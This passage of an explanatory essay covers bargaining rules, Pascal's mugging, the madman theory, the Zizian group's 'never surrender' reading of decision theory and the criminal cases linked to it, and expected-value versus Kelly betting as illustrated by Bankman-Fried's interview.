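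Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6 for himself. Under Yudkowsky's rule, she agrees with a probability just under 5/6. The demand earns the proposer slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so he would have done better to ask for $5. In general, she agrees to a demand of *x* dollars with a probability a little below 5/*x*, and the amount she subtracts from 5/*x* grows slightly with the demand. Committing to his demand early doesn't help him, because she treats it the same way no matter when he made it.

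The rule is gentler than real people are. The table compares it with acceptance rates from one experiment that *Ultimatum game* reports.

| Proposer demands | Responder is left | Agrees under the rule (just under) | Proposer's average | People who agreed | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | always agrees | $5.00 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $6 | $4 | 83.3% | just under $5 | 79% | $4.74 |
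| $7 | $3 | 71.4% | just under $5 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | $2 | 62.5% | just under $5 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | $1 | 55.6% | just under $5 | 20% | $1.80 |

People also accept $2 far more often when they know that the rules stopped the proposer from offering more. They seem to respond to his choice as well as to the amount. This is close to the distinction between a robot and a field, and people draw it without needing any theory.

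Yudkowsky's rule loses money when people honestly disagree about what is fair. If the proposer sincerely believes that $6 of the $10 is his fair share, the deal still fails about one time in six, and the pair average $8.33 between them instead of $10. Rejecting every offer below $5 would cost much more, because two people whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would get nothing. The rule therefore works best when both sides roughly agree on what is fair. Half each is an obvious way to divide $10, but a fair price can be harder to find. If a used car is worth $5,000 to its only seller and $8,000 to its only buyer, an even split of the gain would put the price at $6,500. The seller can't work that out unless she knows what the car is worth to the buyer, who has every reason to understate it.

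The proposer must also know that the responder follows the rule, and must adjust his demand to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) questions whether she can count on this. To avoid being exploited, she has deliberately chosen a policy that doesn't change in response to his. He may reason the same way, expect most people to give in to an unconditional demand, and make one. Intelligence doesn't guarantee that they will avoid this, because how well a bargaining policy works depends on whom one meets, and two capable agents may have learned from different opponents. The essay still expects smart agents mostly to avoid catastrophic conflict, but argues that the fair rule solves the whole problem only if nearly everyone adopts it or responds to it.

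In chicken, if the fair outcome is for both drivers to swerve, the rule implies that a driver facing an opponent committed to going straight should go straight herself slightly more than once in 101 games. This brings the opponent's average gain just below zero, so opponents who know she follows the rule have no reason to commit. If they commit anyway, she has about an even chance of dying within 70 games. According to *Ultimatum game*, nobody has derived a formal solution from first principles in any plausible system, so a reader who adopts the rule is relying on an informal proposal.

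DiGiovanni's agenda is about a partial remedy called a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For example, they might make the same demands as before but agree to honour the result of a simulated war if talks fail, instead of fighting a real one. He mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent. The parties don't need to agree on what is fair, but they may disagree about which improvement to adopt, and each may worry that the other will demand more once failure is less harmful.

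### Pascal's mugging

A threat usually has to be believable, but in Pascal's mugging the person making the demand promises or threatens something so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to outweigh what the victim would lose by obeying. The stake is finite, unlike the infinite one in Pascal's wager.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, tells it as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the mathematician Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to him. The mugger says he has magic powers and will repay Pascal in extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that this is true and that the mugger will keep his word. The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion days:

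10¹⁸ days × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 days

Pascal hands over the wallet because he gives up one day by doing so and gains 100 on average. The mugger has heard that Pascal is committed to maximising expected utility, so he knows the argument will work. He also gets Pascal to name a probability before he names the reward, so he can make the reward as large as he needs.

In Yudkowsky's earlier forum post, *Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill an unimaginable number of people. Yudkowsky wanted to show that the problem isn't just one person's gullibility. Formal versions of Occam's razor give a hypothesis less probability the longer its description is, however many people it involves. In the notation Yudkowsky uses, 3^3 is 27 and 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one symbol multiplies the number of victims by hundreds of billions but barely lengthens the description,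 so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

The philosopher Peter Baumann replies that Pascal should trust the mugger less the more he promises. If the probability falls at least tenfold whenever the promise grows tenfold, a bigger promise never makes a better offer. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic to deliver a large reward as a small one. Pascal mainly doubts that the magic exists, and the size of the promise hardly affects that doubt. The objection seems hasty, since a liar has more reason than an honest man to keep raising his offer, but it does show that the probability needn't fall fast enough to offset the bigger promise.

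Robin Hanson proposed a stronger penalty. Very few people can decide the fate of a vast number of others, so anyone who seems able to should doubt it in proportion to that number. This penalty causes trouble when evidence supports the claim. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who assigns a probability below one in a googolplex to a stranger's claim that he can save a googolplex of lives. The stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. She should still believe he is a fraud, given the probability she assigned.

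Other replies do not change the probability. One is that refusing may carry an equally small chance of an equally vast reward, so the two roughly cancel, as rival gods do in the reply to Pascal's wager. Another is that the victim may cap how much any outcome can matter to her, but she would then be indifferent between some enormous disasters and still larger ones. Russell (2022) continues the story in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, where a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility. The two then discuss how much this would help him plan against future muggings.

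None of these replies has settled the matter, but an ordinary victim has a simpler reason to refuse. Anyone can make such a promise for free, and a person known to pay will attract more people who make it. If the victim expects one offer in 10 quadrillion to be honest, she will run out of money long before she receives an honest one.

Pascal's mugging is harder to dismiss when the mugger doesn't claim magic powers. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger brings research on human extinction, from which Pascal learns that the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years and that ten quadrillion people could live in the future. On those figures, reducing the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion is worth ten lives on average. People can use the same calculation to request money, unpaid work or silence, and can choose the probability themselves. Spending a lot to guard against an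 unlikely disaster is sometimes reasonable, as with fire insurance, but insurers can estimate the risk from records of past fires. Before paying, a donor can ask for independent evidence that her contribution would change the odds at all.

### The madman theory

In March 1959, Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at Harvard, gave a series of public lectures on coercion. The Harvard Crimson's *Ellsberg Weighs Crisis in Berlin* reported his view that each superpower had to try to threaten the other into a corner without committing itself to war.

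In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprinted lecture, Ellsberg (1968) describes a game in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener then accepts her choice or punishes her. Punishing her usually leaves the threatener worse off, so his threat is implausible from the start. Ellsberg lists four ways to make it plausible enough. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, stake something he will lose if he backs down, make the victim unsure what it would be rational for him to do, or appear irrational. Ellsberg adds that some threateners, such as Hitler, really are irrational. He concludes that successful blackmail is an art that can't be learned from logic alone, because each side's estimates of the risks are subjective.

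In chicken, the opponent swerves once she sees more than a 1% chance that the driver won't. When the alternative is nuclear war, a leader who seems only slightly unhinged might therefore get his way. Thomas Schelling, another theorist of the period, described a related method that works without a reputation for madness. Few would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor dispute. But as Bostrom explains, a state can credibly threaten to raise the risk of one, for example by starting skirmishes that might escalate or by putting its forces on high alert.

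The phrase "madman theory" comes from H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, who wrote in his 1978 memoir that Nixon wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war, including using nuclear weapons. In October 1969, Nixon secretly raised the readiness of American nuclear forces in ways that Soviet intelligence was likely to notice, and bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols in the far north. Most historians who have studied the alert think he wanted to scare Moscow into pressuring North Vietnam, though some suspect other motives. No settlement followed, and American forces fought on until 1973.

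Nixon may have got the idea from the theorists, but this is conjecture. Ellsberg and Henry Kissinger, later Nixon's national security adviser, had crossed paths at Harvard in the 1950s, according to the magazine Mekong Review. The idea could have reached the White House through Kissinger, but there is no proof in this that it did. Haldeman's account suggests a different source. He wrote that Nixon admired Dwight Eisenhower's hints of nuclear attack in 1953, which Nixon believed had ended the Korean War.

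The pressure that US officials began putting on North Vietnam in 1964 failed. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, suggested that some of those officials may have thought they were repeating the coercion that had seemed to work in the Cuban missile crisis two years earlier.

Feigned madness may work poorly as a threat because a victim gives in only if she thinks that doing so will make her safe, and a man who might do anything might also attack after she has complied. In a statistical study published in 2021, the political scientist Roseanne McManus found that a leader's reputation for madness generally made deterrence less successful. It helped in crises only under some conditions, such as when the perceived madness was slight. Joshua Schwartz's survey experiments, published in 2023, supported the theory somewhat more. Seeming mad gave a leader a limited advantage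 over foreign opponents but reduced his support at home. Neither method can isolate the effect of the reputation itself, because Schwartz's respondents were not heads of government under threat, and the leaders in McManus's study who seemed mad differed from the others in many ways besides their reputations.

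## The Zizian group and its use of decision theory

The Zizians, a small group around a blogger known as Ziz, appear to have believed that a person should actually fight anyone who tries to force her to give in. A leader who feigns madness, by contrast, hopes he will never have to act on it. News agencies have linked the Zizians to six deaths since 2022.

### From a blog to Camp Meeker

Much of what outsiders know about the group's ideas comes from the best-known summary, *The Zizians*, which Mojave wrote to warn readers not to join. Mojave chose quotations from the blog to support that warning, so the summary calls for some caution. But *The Zizians* mentions none of the killings and treats a 2019 protest as recent, so it probably predates the killings. Its account of the group's beliefs is therefore unlikely to have been invented afterward to explain them.

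Ziz LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on the risks of AI. She blogged first about motivation and habits, and later about ethics. She also started the Rationalist Fleet, a plan for people to live on boats so that they could avoid the area's high rents and have more time to study. It went badly, and her posts grew more bitter. She eventually accused two rationalist organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, of financial and sexual crimes.

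In 2019, LaSota and four others went to Camp Meeker in California, where CFAR was about to hold an alumni reunion. They wore masks and black robes. The police followed their procedure for a mass shooting and sent several cars, a SWAT team and a helicopter. Witnesses said the five screamed at the officers around them. The five turned out to be unarmed. The police arrested four of them and let the fifth go without charge.

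### The deaths and the charges

In 2022, according to prosecutors, members of the group attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in California. One member died during the attack. Lind survived and became the main witness in the case. On 31 December that year, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead at their home in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed on 17 January 2025, before he could testify.

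Three days later, Border Patrol agents in Vermont stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut and Felix Bauckholt. NEPM's *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. According to court records, Youngblut got out and fired a handgun "without warning". Agent David Maland died in the shootout. Agents wounded Youngblut and killed Bauckholt, who they said had tried to draw a gun.

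Youngblut's lawyers question the reason for the stop. Officials had said it was an immigration check, prompted by a database that wrongly listed Bauckholt's visa as expired. In a July 2026 filing, the defence claimed that the agents already knew the visa was valid, and that more than thirty minutes passed before they decided to remove the pair from the car by force on suspicion of "alien smuggling".

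On 16 February 2025, police in Maryland arrested LaSota, Michelle Zajko and Daniel Blank, who were living in box trucks on someone else's land. The main cases stood as follows when they were last reported:

| Accusation | Defendant | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on Lind in 2022 | Two members of the group | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Murder of Richard and Rita Zajko | Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; denies it |
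| Killing of Lind in 2025 | Maximilian Snyder | Awaiting trial in February 2026 |
| Murder of David Maland | Teresa Youngblut | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in September 2026 |
| Possession of guns by a fugitive | Ziz LaSota | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial in November 2026 |

None of these charges has led to a verdict. According to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, no case against any of the seven had gone to trial by February 2026. Youngblut could face the death penalty. Keays (2026) reports in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’* that her hearing on 28 September was the first in more than a year. The judge was worried that prosecutors and defence lawyers were exchanging evidence too slowly, and set another hearing for 23 November.

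The case against Michelle Zajko is circumstantial. "We don't have a smoking gun," the district attorney said, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. He cited shell casings from her yard in Vermont that matched those at her parents' house, as well as text messages. He also said she had not acted alone, but that he didn't know who had helped her. She has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself, according to ABC News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Prosecutors in Vermont separately accuse her of lying to a dealer to buy the gun that killed Maland.

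Nobody has charged LaSota with any of the killings (Moise, 2026, *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*). She faces up to 15 years in prison on the federal gun charge. Fenton reported on 12 November that she would represent herself (2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*). Officials call her the group's leader, but her lawyers say she rejects the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends formed a cult.

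LaSota, Zajko and Blank also faced state charges in Maryland over trespassing, guns and drugs. None of the reported charges against Blank is for a killing. Ngo reports in *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* that the state suspended its case against LaSota in August and that Blank has been out on bond since February. Ngo is openly hostile to the group, and other outlets do not seem to have reported either point.

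### Never surrender

Mojave traces the group's conduct to FDT. On the group's reading, an agent who gives in to a demand for surrender has a strategy that others can exploit. If she fights bitterly instead, coercing her is not worth the trouble and nobody tries. The group therefore held that surrender was never valid. Mojave lists two of its phrases for this, "nosell" and "collapse the timeline". The second may refer to the idea in FDT that an agent's refusal can make the situation she is in impossible, so that the threat never happened.

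The rule that Brennan attributes to the group, always escalating when threatened, goes further than refusing threats, and the argument for refusal doesn't support it. That argument is for withholding what the threatener wants, and a victim can refuse to pay a blackmailer without attacking him. Attacking him has its own downsides and gives him a new reason to hurt her. A policy of retaliation can deter people only if they know about it beforehand. If Youngblut did fire without warning, a policy the agents knew nothing about can't have deterred them from stopping the car.

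The group also made threats. LaSota wrote that she had spent a long time "suffering from Basilisks", and Mojave thinks she dealt with the fear by trying to become one herself. In the pamphlet for Camp Meeker, the group promised that "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". Mojave takes this as a warning to people who work towards advanced AI but are not vegan, since an AI with ordinary human values might allow animals to go on suffering. On that reading, it is the same kind of threat as Roko's basilisk, made on behalf of animals. The pamphlet also shows that confused and adversarial uptake can occur in the same person, who can sincerely believe an argument about punishment and use it to frighten others.

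### Why the rule fails against police and courts

With the police, the condition that fails most clearly is that the other party threatens refusers less often than people who give in, because an officer with a warrant comes whether or not the person would give in.

Signs of a readiness to fight can bring more police. At Camp Meeker, the masks and robes helped lead police to treat a protest as a possible mass shooting. In Vermont, according to prosecutors, a hotel employee called the police days before the stop because Youngblut and Bauckholt had checked in wearing black tactical clothing, and Youngblut seemed to be carrying a gun. If refusers attract more threats than people who comply, refusing is the better policy only when they would lose less by fighting than by giving in, which is almost never true against armed officers.

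A police officer at a shootout doesn't decide whether the state enforces its laws, and if that officer is killed, others will come. The risk to the officer may therefore only seem to meet the condition that carrying out a threat harms the threatener.

The other two conditions usually aren't met either. The police seldom know a suspect's policy, and most arrests are not threats in the relevant sense, because the police would still make them even if every suspect resisted.

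Courts are similar, since a judge doesn't select defendants for their willingness to cooperate. A defendant who refuses to take part still gets a trial, but with a weaker defence. Plea bargaining is a partial exception, because prosecutors rely on most defendants accepting a lighter sentence under threat of a heavier one at trial. If most refused, prosecutors would run out of time and have to drop cases or make better offers. One defendant's refusal hardly affects their workload, but she may have an ordinary reason to refuse, such as being innocent. The Independent's *Members of Zizians group attend hearing ahead of Maryland trespassing trial* reports that LaSota accused prosecutors of pressing the three defendants to commit perjury by accepting plea deals, an objection that doesn't depend on decision theory.

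A landlord is somewhere in between. He may decide that a combative tenant isn't worth the trouble, so refusing to leave could get her a few more months. But he can also take the dispute to court, and a court order doesn't depend on how much trouble she is.

Mojave accepts that the group's reasoning is often valid, but objects that its members ignored differences in power. This objection is nearly right, though a weak party can sometimes deter a strong one. For example, a shopkeeper known for calling the police may deter a gang that has easier shops to rob. Deterrence depends on whether the stronger side chooses its targets by how much trouble they will cause. The police mostly don't, and a follower of FDT who understood this would surrender to them.

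### Self-blackmail

In an early post called "Self-Blackmail", LaSota described a way of using threats on herself. She wrote commitments in a file, and she believed that if she ever broke one, the file would permanently lose its power over her. Each new commitment therefore put all later uses of the file at stake, which gave her a strong reason to do even a tedious task. Nobody had to enforce the threat, because once she had broken one commitment, she would know that she could break another.

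The method is fragile, because someone who keeps each commitment with 98% probability has only a 36% chance of keeping fifty in a row (0.98⁵⁰). LaSota's file stopped working when she demanded too much of herself.

She then criticised the technique. The person who writes a commitment may know less than the person who later has to keep it. Reluctance to do a task can be a sign that the task isn't worth doing, but the file treats it as weakness. Putting everything at stake each time also makes a mistaken plan very hard to abandon.

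The rule against surrender has a similar flaw if its followers think that giving in once will give them a lifelong reputation as people whom others can coerce. A single surrender usually does less damage to a reputation than that. For example, a blackmailer who hears that a woman once went quietly with the police learns very little about whether she would pay him.

### Did the members act on the theory?

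Brennan thinks the group's members attacked their landlord and shot at the police because they really believed in escalating when threatened. Brennan points out that they argued seriously and coherently for their version of decision theory long before any of the violence. Some of those accused also had little contact with the group. Snyder seems to have known LaSota mainly from her blog, so nobody had much chance to control him through isolation or sleep deprivation.

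Brennan also calls any account of the group's inner life "inherently speculative", since the group has no former members to interview and current members tend to avoid their old friends. The claim about motives is therefore stated too confidently. It also assumes the accusations are true, though no jury has yet decided them.

The theory fits the Vermont shooting best, if the prosecution's account is true. Lind was about to testify when he was killed, so the motive may have been the more ordinary one of silencing a witness. The theory fits the deaths in Pennsylvania worst. Prosecutors there describe a daughter estranged from her parents, whose mother had sent her an apology a few hours before the shooting. Nothing in their account resembles a threat that the theory would require someone to resist.

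LaSota's record also counts against a simple version of Brennan's view. The police confronted her at Camp Meeker, at a Pennsylvania hotel after the Zajkos' deaths, and in Maryland, and nobody died. In Maryland, prosecutors charged all three defendants with hindering an officer and Zajko with resisting arrest, and they say the three had guns, but there was no shootout. If the person best known for the rule doesn't always fight to the death, the rule alone can't explain why others might. Defenders of Brennan's view could answer that people often fail to live up to beliefs they sincerely hold.

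### Other explanations

Mojave puts more weight on LaSota's influence and calls her a master manipulator. According to Mojave, LaSota urged recruits to leave friends and partners, and told them that they were only half good while she was wholly good. A private vocabulary separated members from everyone else. This explanation fits Snyder's case less well if he barely knew her, though a writer can also influence strangers through a blog. A leader's influence is hard to separate from the influence of her ideas when followers meet both in the same posts.

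Isolation could have mattered with or without a manipulative leader. Someone whose friends all accept the rule against surrender will rarely hear anyone explain why it doesn't apply to the police. Brennan agrees that isolation probably made the group's beliefs seem more plausible. Many members of such groups also lack money, stable housing or a family they can return to, which makes leaving harder, though many people in the same position never hurt anyone.

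Brennan also mentions mental illness and trauma as common in troubled groups, but there is little public evidence about whether this was true of the Zizians. In 2026, a judge granted a request to evaluate whether LaSota was competent to stand trial, meaning whether she could understand the case and help with her defence. Such an evaluation doesn't establish her state of mind years earlier, or anything about the people accused of the killings.

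The group's morality may explain more. Mojave writes that its members think real morality is simple and that Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, had already worked it out. They give animals roughly the same moral worth as people. In one post, LaSota recalled weighing the deaths of four ants in a bathtub as she would those of four people, then killing them so that she could shower before work. She classed about 95% of humanity as "nongood".

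Someone who believes that society is committing mass murder may see surrendering to its police as taking part in it. She could then fight them even if she knew it would deter nobody, and she would need no decision theory to justify doing so. Several of Brennan's interviewees similarly thought that consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter, was among the riskiest ideas to act on. But many people believe that killing animals is as bad as killing humans, and very few of them attack anyone.

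Members of the group also had grievances throughout its history. LaSota fell out with CFAR before the protest. Zajko has claimed that the authorities arrested her and her friends to stop them from clearing Youngblut. But complaints made after an arrest can't explain what led to it, and defendants have reasons to make them even if they are false.

Several of these explanations could be true together. The group's morality could have led members to see other people as enemies, their isolation could have kept them from hearing criticism, and the theory could have given them a reason not to back down. The evidence makes it plausible that the theory made some confrontations more dangerous, but it doesn't support the claim that the theory accounts for all six deaths.

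### What evidence would help

Private messages and notes from before each event would be the most useful evidence. If they show a member reasoning that yielding would invite coercion, they would support Brennan's explanation. Instructions from LaSota would suggest her influence, and plans to stop a witness from testifying would suggest a more ordinary motive. The trials may make some of this evidence public. Youngblut's lawyers have asked the court to order the government to preserve its communications and surveillance records, and the Pennsylvania prosecutors already have some of Zajko's text messages.

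The order of events also matters, since a belief that a member adopted years before a fight could have caused it, but one first expressed afterwards may be an excuse. Researchers could also compare the members with people who read the same blog and accepted the rule but kept their jobs and old friends. If those readers live peacefully, the theory alone is not enough to cause violence. The theory may not have been needed at all if isolated groups with similar morals but no decision theory are just as violent.

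None of this would show how often decision theory leads to violence. Mojave counted at least nine people who supported LaSota's ideas, and seven people with ties to the group were in jail in February 2026. Dividing one number by the other would be a mistake, because they come from different years and may not describe the same people. Nobody knows how many people have read the blog, and far more have read about FDT elsewhere. If seven readers went on to face charges, the rate would be about one in 1,400 with 10,000 readers, or about one in 143,000 with a million.

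The seven are also not independent cases. Most of them knew each other, so they are closer to a single observation than to seven.

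## Ideas that look safe and ideas that are safe to use

The argument for refusing threats looks safe. It is a piece of algebra about blackmailers, a reader can check every line, and nothing in it appears dangerous. An idea is safe to use if it does little harm when ordinary people act on it and make ordinary mistakes. Checking the algebra can't show this, because the harm also depends on who uses the idea and how often they get it wrong.

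Suppose an idea earns a reader $100 when she applies it correctly and costs her $10,000 when she doesn't. If she misapplies it one time in twenty, she loses an average of 0.05 × $10,000 − 0.95 × $100 = $405 each time she uses it. The idea is correct, but she is better off without it unless she cuts her error rate below about 1%.

An idea can also look frightening but have no effect on its readers. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity terribly to the extent that people don't follow Kant's ethics. If the demon existed, everyone would have an overwhelming reason to become a Kantian. But Railton gives no reason to believe in the demon, and it is hard to imagine a reader becoming a Kantian out of fear.

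| | Safe to use | Dangerous to use |
|---|---|---|
| Looks safe | Cooperating with a flatmate for as long as she does the same | Always taking the bet with the highest average return |
| Looks frightening | Railton's demon | Feigning madness so that others give in |

Someone who wrongly trusts her flatmate to share the cleaning does it alone for a week and then stops, so the mistake does little harm. Roko's basilisk is harder to classify as safe or unsafe, because it left most readers untroubled but worried a few for months.

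### What makes an act right and how to choose one

Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, the standard an act must meet to be right, from a decision procedure, the method a person uses to choose. Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Critics had complained that applying it led to practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they were confusing a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure.

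Railton shows that trying to work out the best action can keep a person from taking it. A timid employee knows that if he stops to deliberate about asking for a raise, he will lose his nerve, so he does best not to deliberate. Someone who has to act fast in an emergency is in a similar position. Railton uses the term "sophisticated consequentialist" for a person who is committed to the best outcome but doesn't insist on calculating it.

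In a harder example, Juan and his wife Linda live apart and meet every other week. One week she seems low, and he makes an extra trip to see her. The fare could have paid for a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton supposes that this would have done more good, so Juan did the wrong thing by the consequentialist criterion. But if Juan were the kind of man who could stay at home and donate the fare, he might have become more cynical and self-centred, and done less good over his lifetime. Railton concludes that Juan may be right to have a character that sometimes leads him to knowingly do the wrong thing.

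In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules. In decision theory, too, a person who tries to calculate expected values may choose worse than one who follows a few simple rules, even if the rational act is always the one with the highest expected value.

### Theories that advise against believing them

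Some theories go further and imply that a person ought not to accept them. Venkatesh, in *Is act-consequentialism self-effacing?*, calls such a theory self-effacing for that person.

In one of the best-known examples, from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), an island slave escapes by becoming someone who ignores threats. Parfit supposes that she can do this only by coming to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. If it is rational to do whatever is best for oneself, as the self-interest view holds, she should then make herself believe this. But the same view implies that the belief is false.

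Parfit denies that this refutes the self-interest view. A theory of rationality can be true even if believing it makes people worse off. He imagines that Satan makes belief in the best theory, whichever it is, have bad effects by that theory's own standard. It would still be the best theory. Parfit also rejects the opposite inference, that a belief must be true if it is rational to acquire it.

Parfit sees a practical danger in self-effacing theories. Suppose everyone swapped consequentialism for a more useful morality and forgot why. If circumstances later changed and the new morality began to make a nuclear war more likely, nobody would have a reason to revise it. He suggests that a few people should keep believing consequentialism as a precaution, which raises the problem of secret moralities. Someone who has trained herself to ignore every threat has a similar problem on a smaller scale,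 because she has given up the reasoning that would have told her when to make an exception.

The philosopher Bernard Williams objects that a theory nobody should follow has failed at its job, because people want an ethical theory to guide how they think about what to do, and they would have to stop using this one. Parfit answers that the theory would still have an effect, because having once accepted it would have led people to their new beliefs. Railton responds to a related complaint, that his view is too vague to guide anyone. He says that it sets a definite standard, and that which ways of deciding best meet this standard is an empirical question, though he admits it isn't an easy one. *What are the Problems (if any) of Self-Effacing Moral Theories?* considers several such objections, including lack of guidance and self-deception, and argues that they can all be answered.

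These replies may save the theory, but a reader who has only the theory still has to find out which procedure works for someone like her. The argument that convinced her contains no evidence about that.

The answer can also depend on how many other people accept the theory. Venkatesh borrows a case in which a child falls through thin ice while several adults stand around the pond. One adult can go out and save the child, but if two go, they all fall in. An adult who knows that nobody else will move ought to go, although it would be disastrous if everyone did. Similarly, one person willing to break promises for the greater good might achieve a lot while everyone else stays trustworthy, but if everyone were like her, promises would be worthless. Venkatesh therefore thinks act consequentialism may be self-effacing for groups but not for individuals. He finds this odd, because a group might then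 have to discourage its members from a morality that each of them would be right to accept. An idea can therefore be safe for one careful reader to use but become unsafe once thousands adopt it.

### Staking everything on a 51% chance

Expected-value maximisation, the rule of choosing the option with the best average outcome, looks like simple arithmetic. Suppose a woman with $1,000 can stake any part of it on a toss that she wins 51% of the time. She gains the amount of her stake if she wins and loses it otherwise. Staking everything gives her the highest average outcome, 0.51 × $2,000 = $1,020, a gain of 2%.

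If she does this ten times in a row, her average outcome rises to $1,000 × 1.02¹⁰ = $1,219. But to have anything left, she must win every toss, and the chance of that is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12%. About one player in 840 finishes with $1,024,000, which accounts for the entire average, and the rest finish with nothing.

For any fixed number of rounds, staking everything every time gives the highest average result, so each bet is correct by the rule. But if she never stops, she is certain to lose everything eventually, on average after about two rounds.

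### What Bankman-Fried said

In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian, and felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, judging a gamble only by its average result. Cowen then offered him a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing, and asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

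Bankman-Fried raised two caveats. The second Earth had to be somewhere people wouldn't have settled anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that the bet was as described. He then accepted the hypothetical. Cowen asked whether repeated play would end in nonexistence, and mentioned the St Petersburg paradox, a puzzle about a game with an infinite average prize that hardly anyone would pay much to play. "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence," Bankman-Fried answered. He defended continuing to play, though he never said outright that he would.

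He had stopped eating meat altogether because a simple rule worked better for him than applying his own criterion at each meal. He told Cowen that he had no objection in principle to eating animals that had lived happy lives, but that judging each case took too much thought. For six months before he adopted the rule, he had gone to the cafeteria meaning to choose something vegetarian and came back with a steak and cheese sandwich.

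A court later sentenced Sam Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers, as Confino reports in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (2024). His interview with Tyler Cowen suggests that near-certain ruin didn't put him off in principle, but that isn't enough to explain the fraud. Cowen had asked about imaginary Earths, and neither man mentioned customers' money in that exchange. A risk-neutral person can gamble her own fortune and leave other people's deposits alone, and people commit fraud without any theory of expected value. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, quoted the exchange again in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). The warning in the title is fair, because a financier who defends such bets in public gives his customers a reason to take their money elsewhere.

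### What logarithmic utility and the Kelly rule advise

Most people don't value money in proportion to the amount. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, which makes every doubling of wealth equally valuable, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 is worth as much as going from $1 million to $2 million. Under this model, losing everything is infinitely bad, so a person would never stake all she has, even with a 99.9999% chance of winning.

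If she stakes a fraction *f* of her money on the 51% toss, her expected gain in utility is

0.51 × ln(1 + *f*) + 0.49 × ln(1 − *f*)

This is highest when *f* = 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so she should stake 2% of what she has each time. The Kelly rule, named after the Bell Labs researcher John Kelly, gives the same answer, and the case for it doesn't depend on anyone's utility. Over a long enough series of such bets, someone who follows it will almost certainly end up richer than someone who always stakes a different fraction.

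The table shows what $1,000 becomes after 100 rounds. Half of all players do at least as well as the middle result.

| Share staked each round | Average | Middle result |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (Kelly) | $1,041 | $1,020 |
| 4% | $1,083 | $1,000 |
| 10% | $1,221 | $739 |
| 50% | $2,705 | Less than 1 cent |
| 100% | $7,245 | $0 |

As the stake grows, a few enormous winners raise the average while the typical player gets poorer. Staking twice the Kelly share removes all typical growth, so overconfidence is expensive. If a player's true chance of winning an even-money bet is 50.5%, she should stake only 1% of her money, and at 2% she will typically make no gain.

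A defender of risk neutrality can answer that lives are different from dollars, because saving 200 people seems twice as good as saving 100, however many are already safe. Donors also have reason to take more risk than other investors, because they share their causes with other donors. Suppose a cause has $10 billion behind it, and the good it does grows with the logarithm of its funds. The Kelly stake for the whole cause is 2%, or $200 million. If nobody else is betting, a donor with $1 million can stake all of it, but a donor who provides $5 billion of the total should stake only 4% of her fortune.

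Bankman-Fried was much closer to the larger donor. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours had introduced him on its podcast as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruism and related work on the long-term future. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In November 2022, 80,000 Hours added a note withdrawing its endorsement of him. The argument also fails for small donors who all bet on the same toss, because they win or lose together, as one large donor would.

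### Five checks before acting on an idea

A reader who finds an idea convincing can ask five questions before acting on it:

1. Can she verify that its conditions hold?
2. How much will an error cost?
3. Can she undo it?
4. Does it override an ordinary moral rule?
5. Can someone else trigger it?

The list combines ideas from several sources, and nobody has tested whether it improves decisions. The question about conditions comes from the dispute over when refusing threats works, and the question about triggers comes from the problems of blackmail and Pascal's mugging. Parfit's worry about moralities that nobody can revise is one reason to ask whether a step can be undone.

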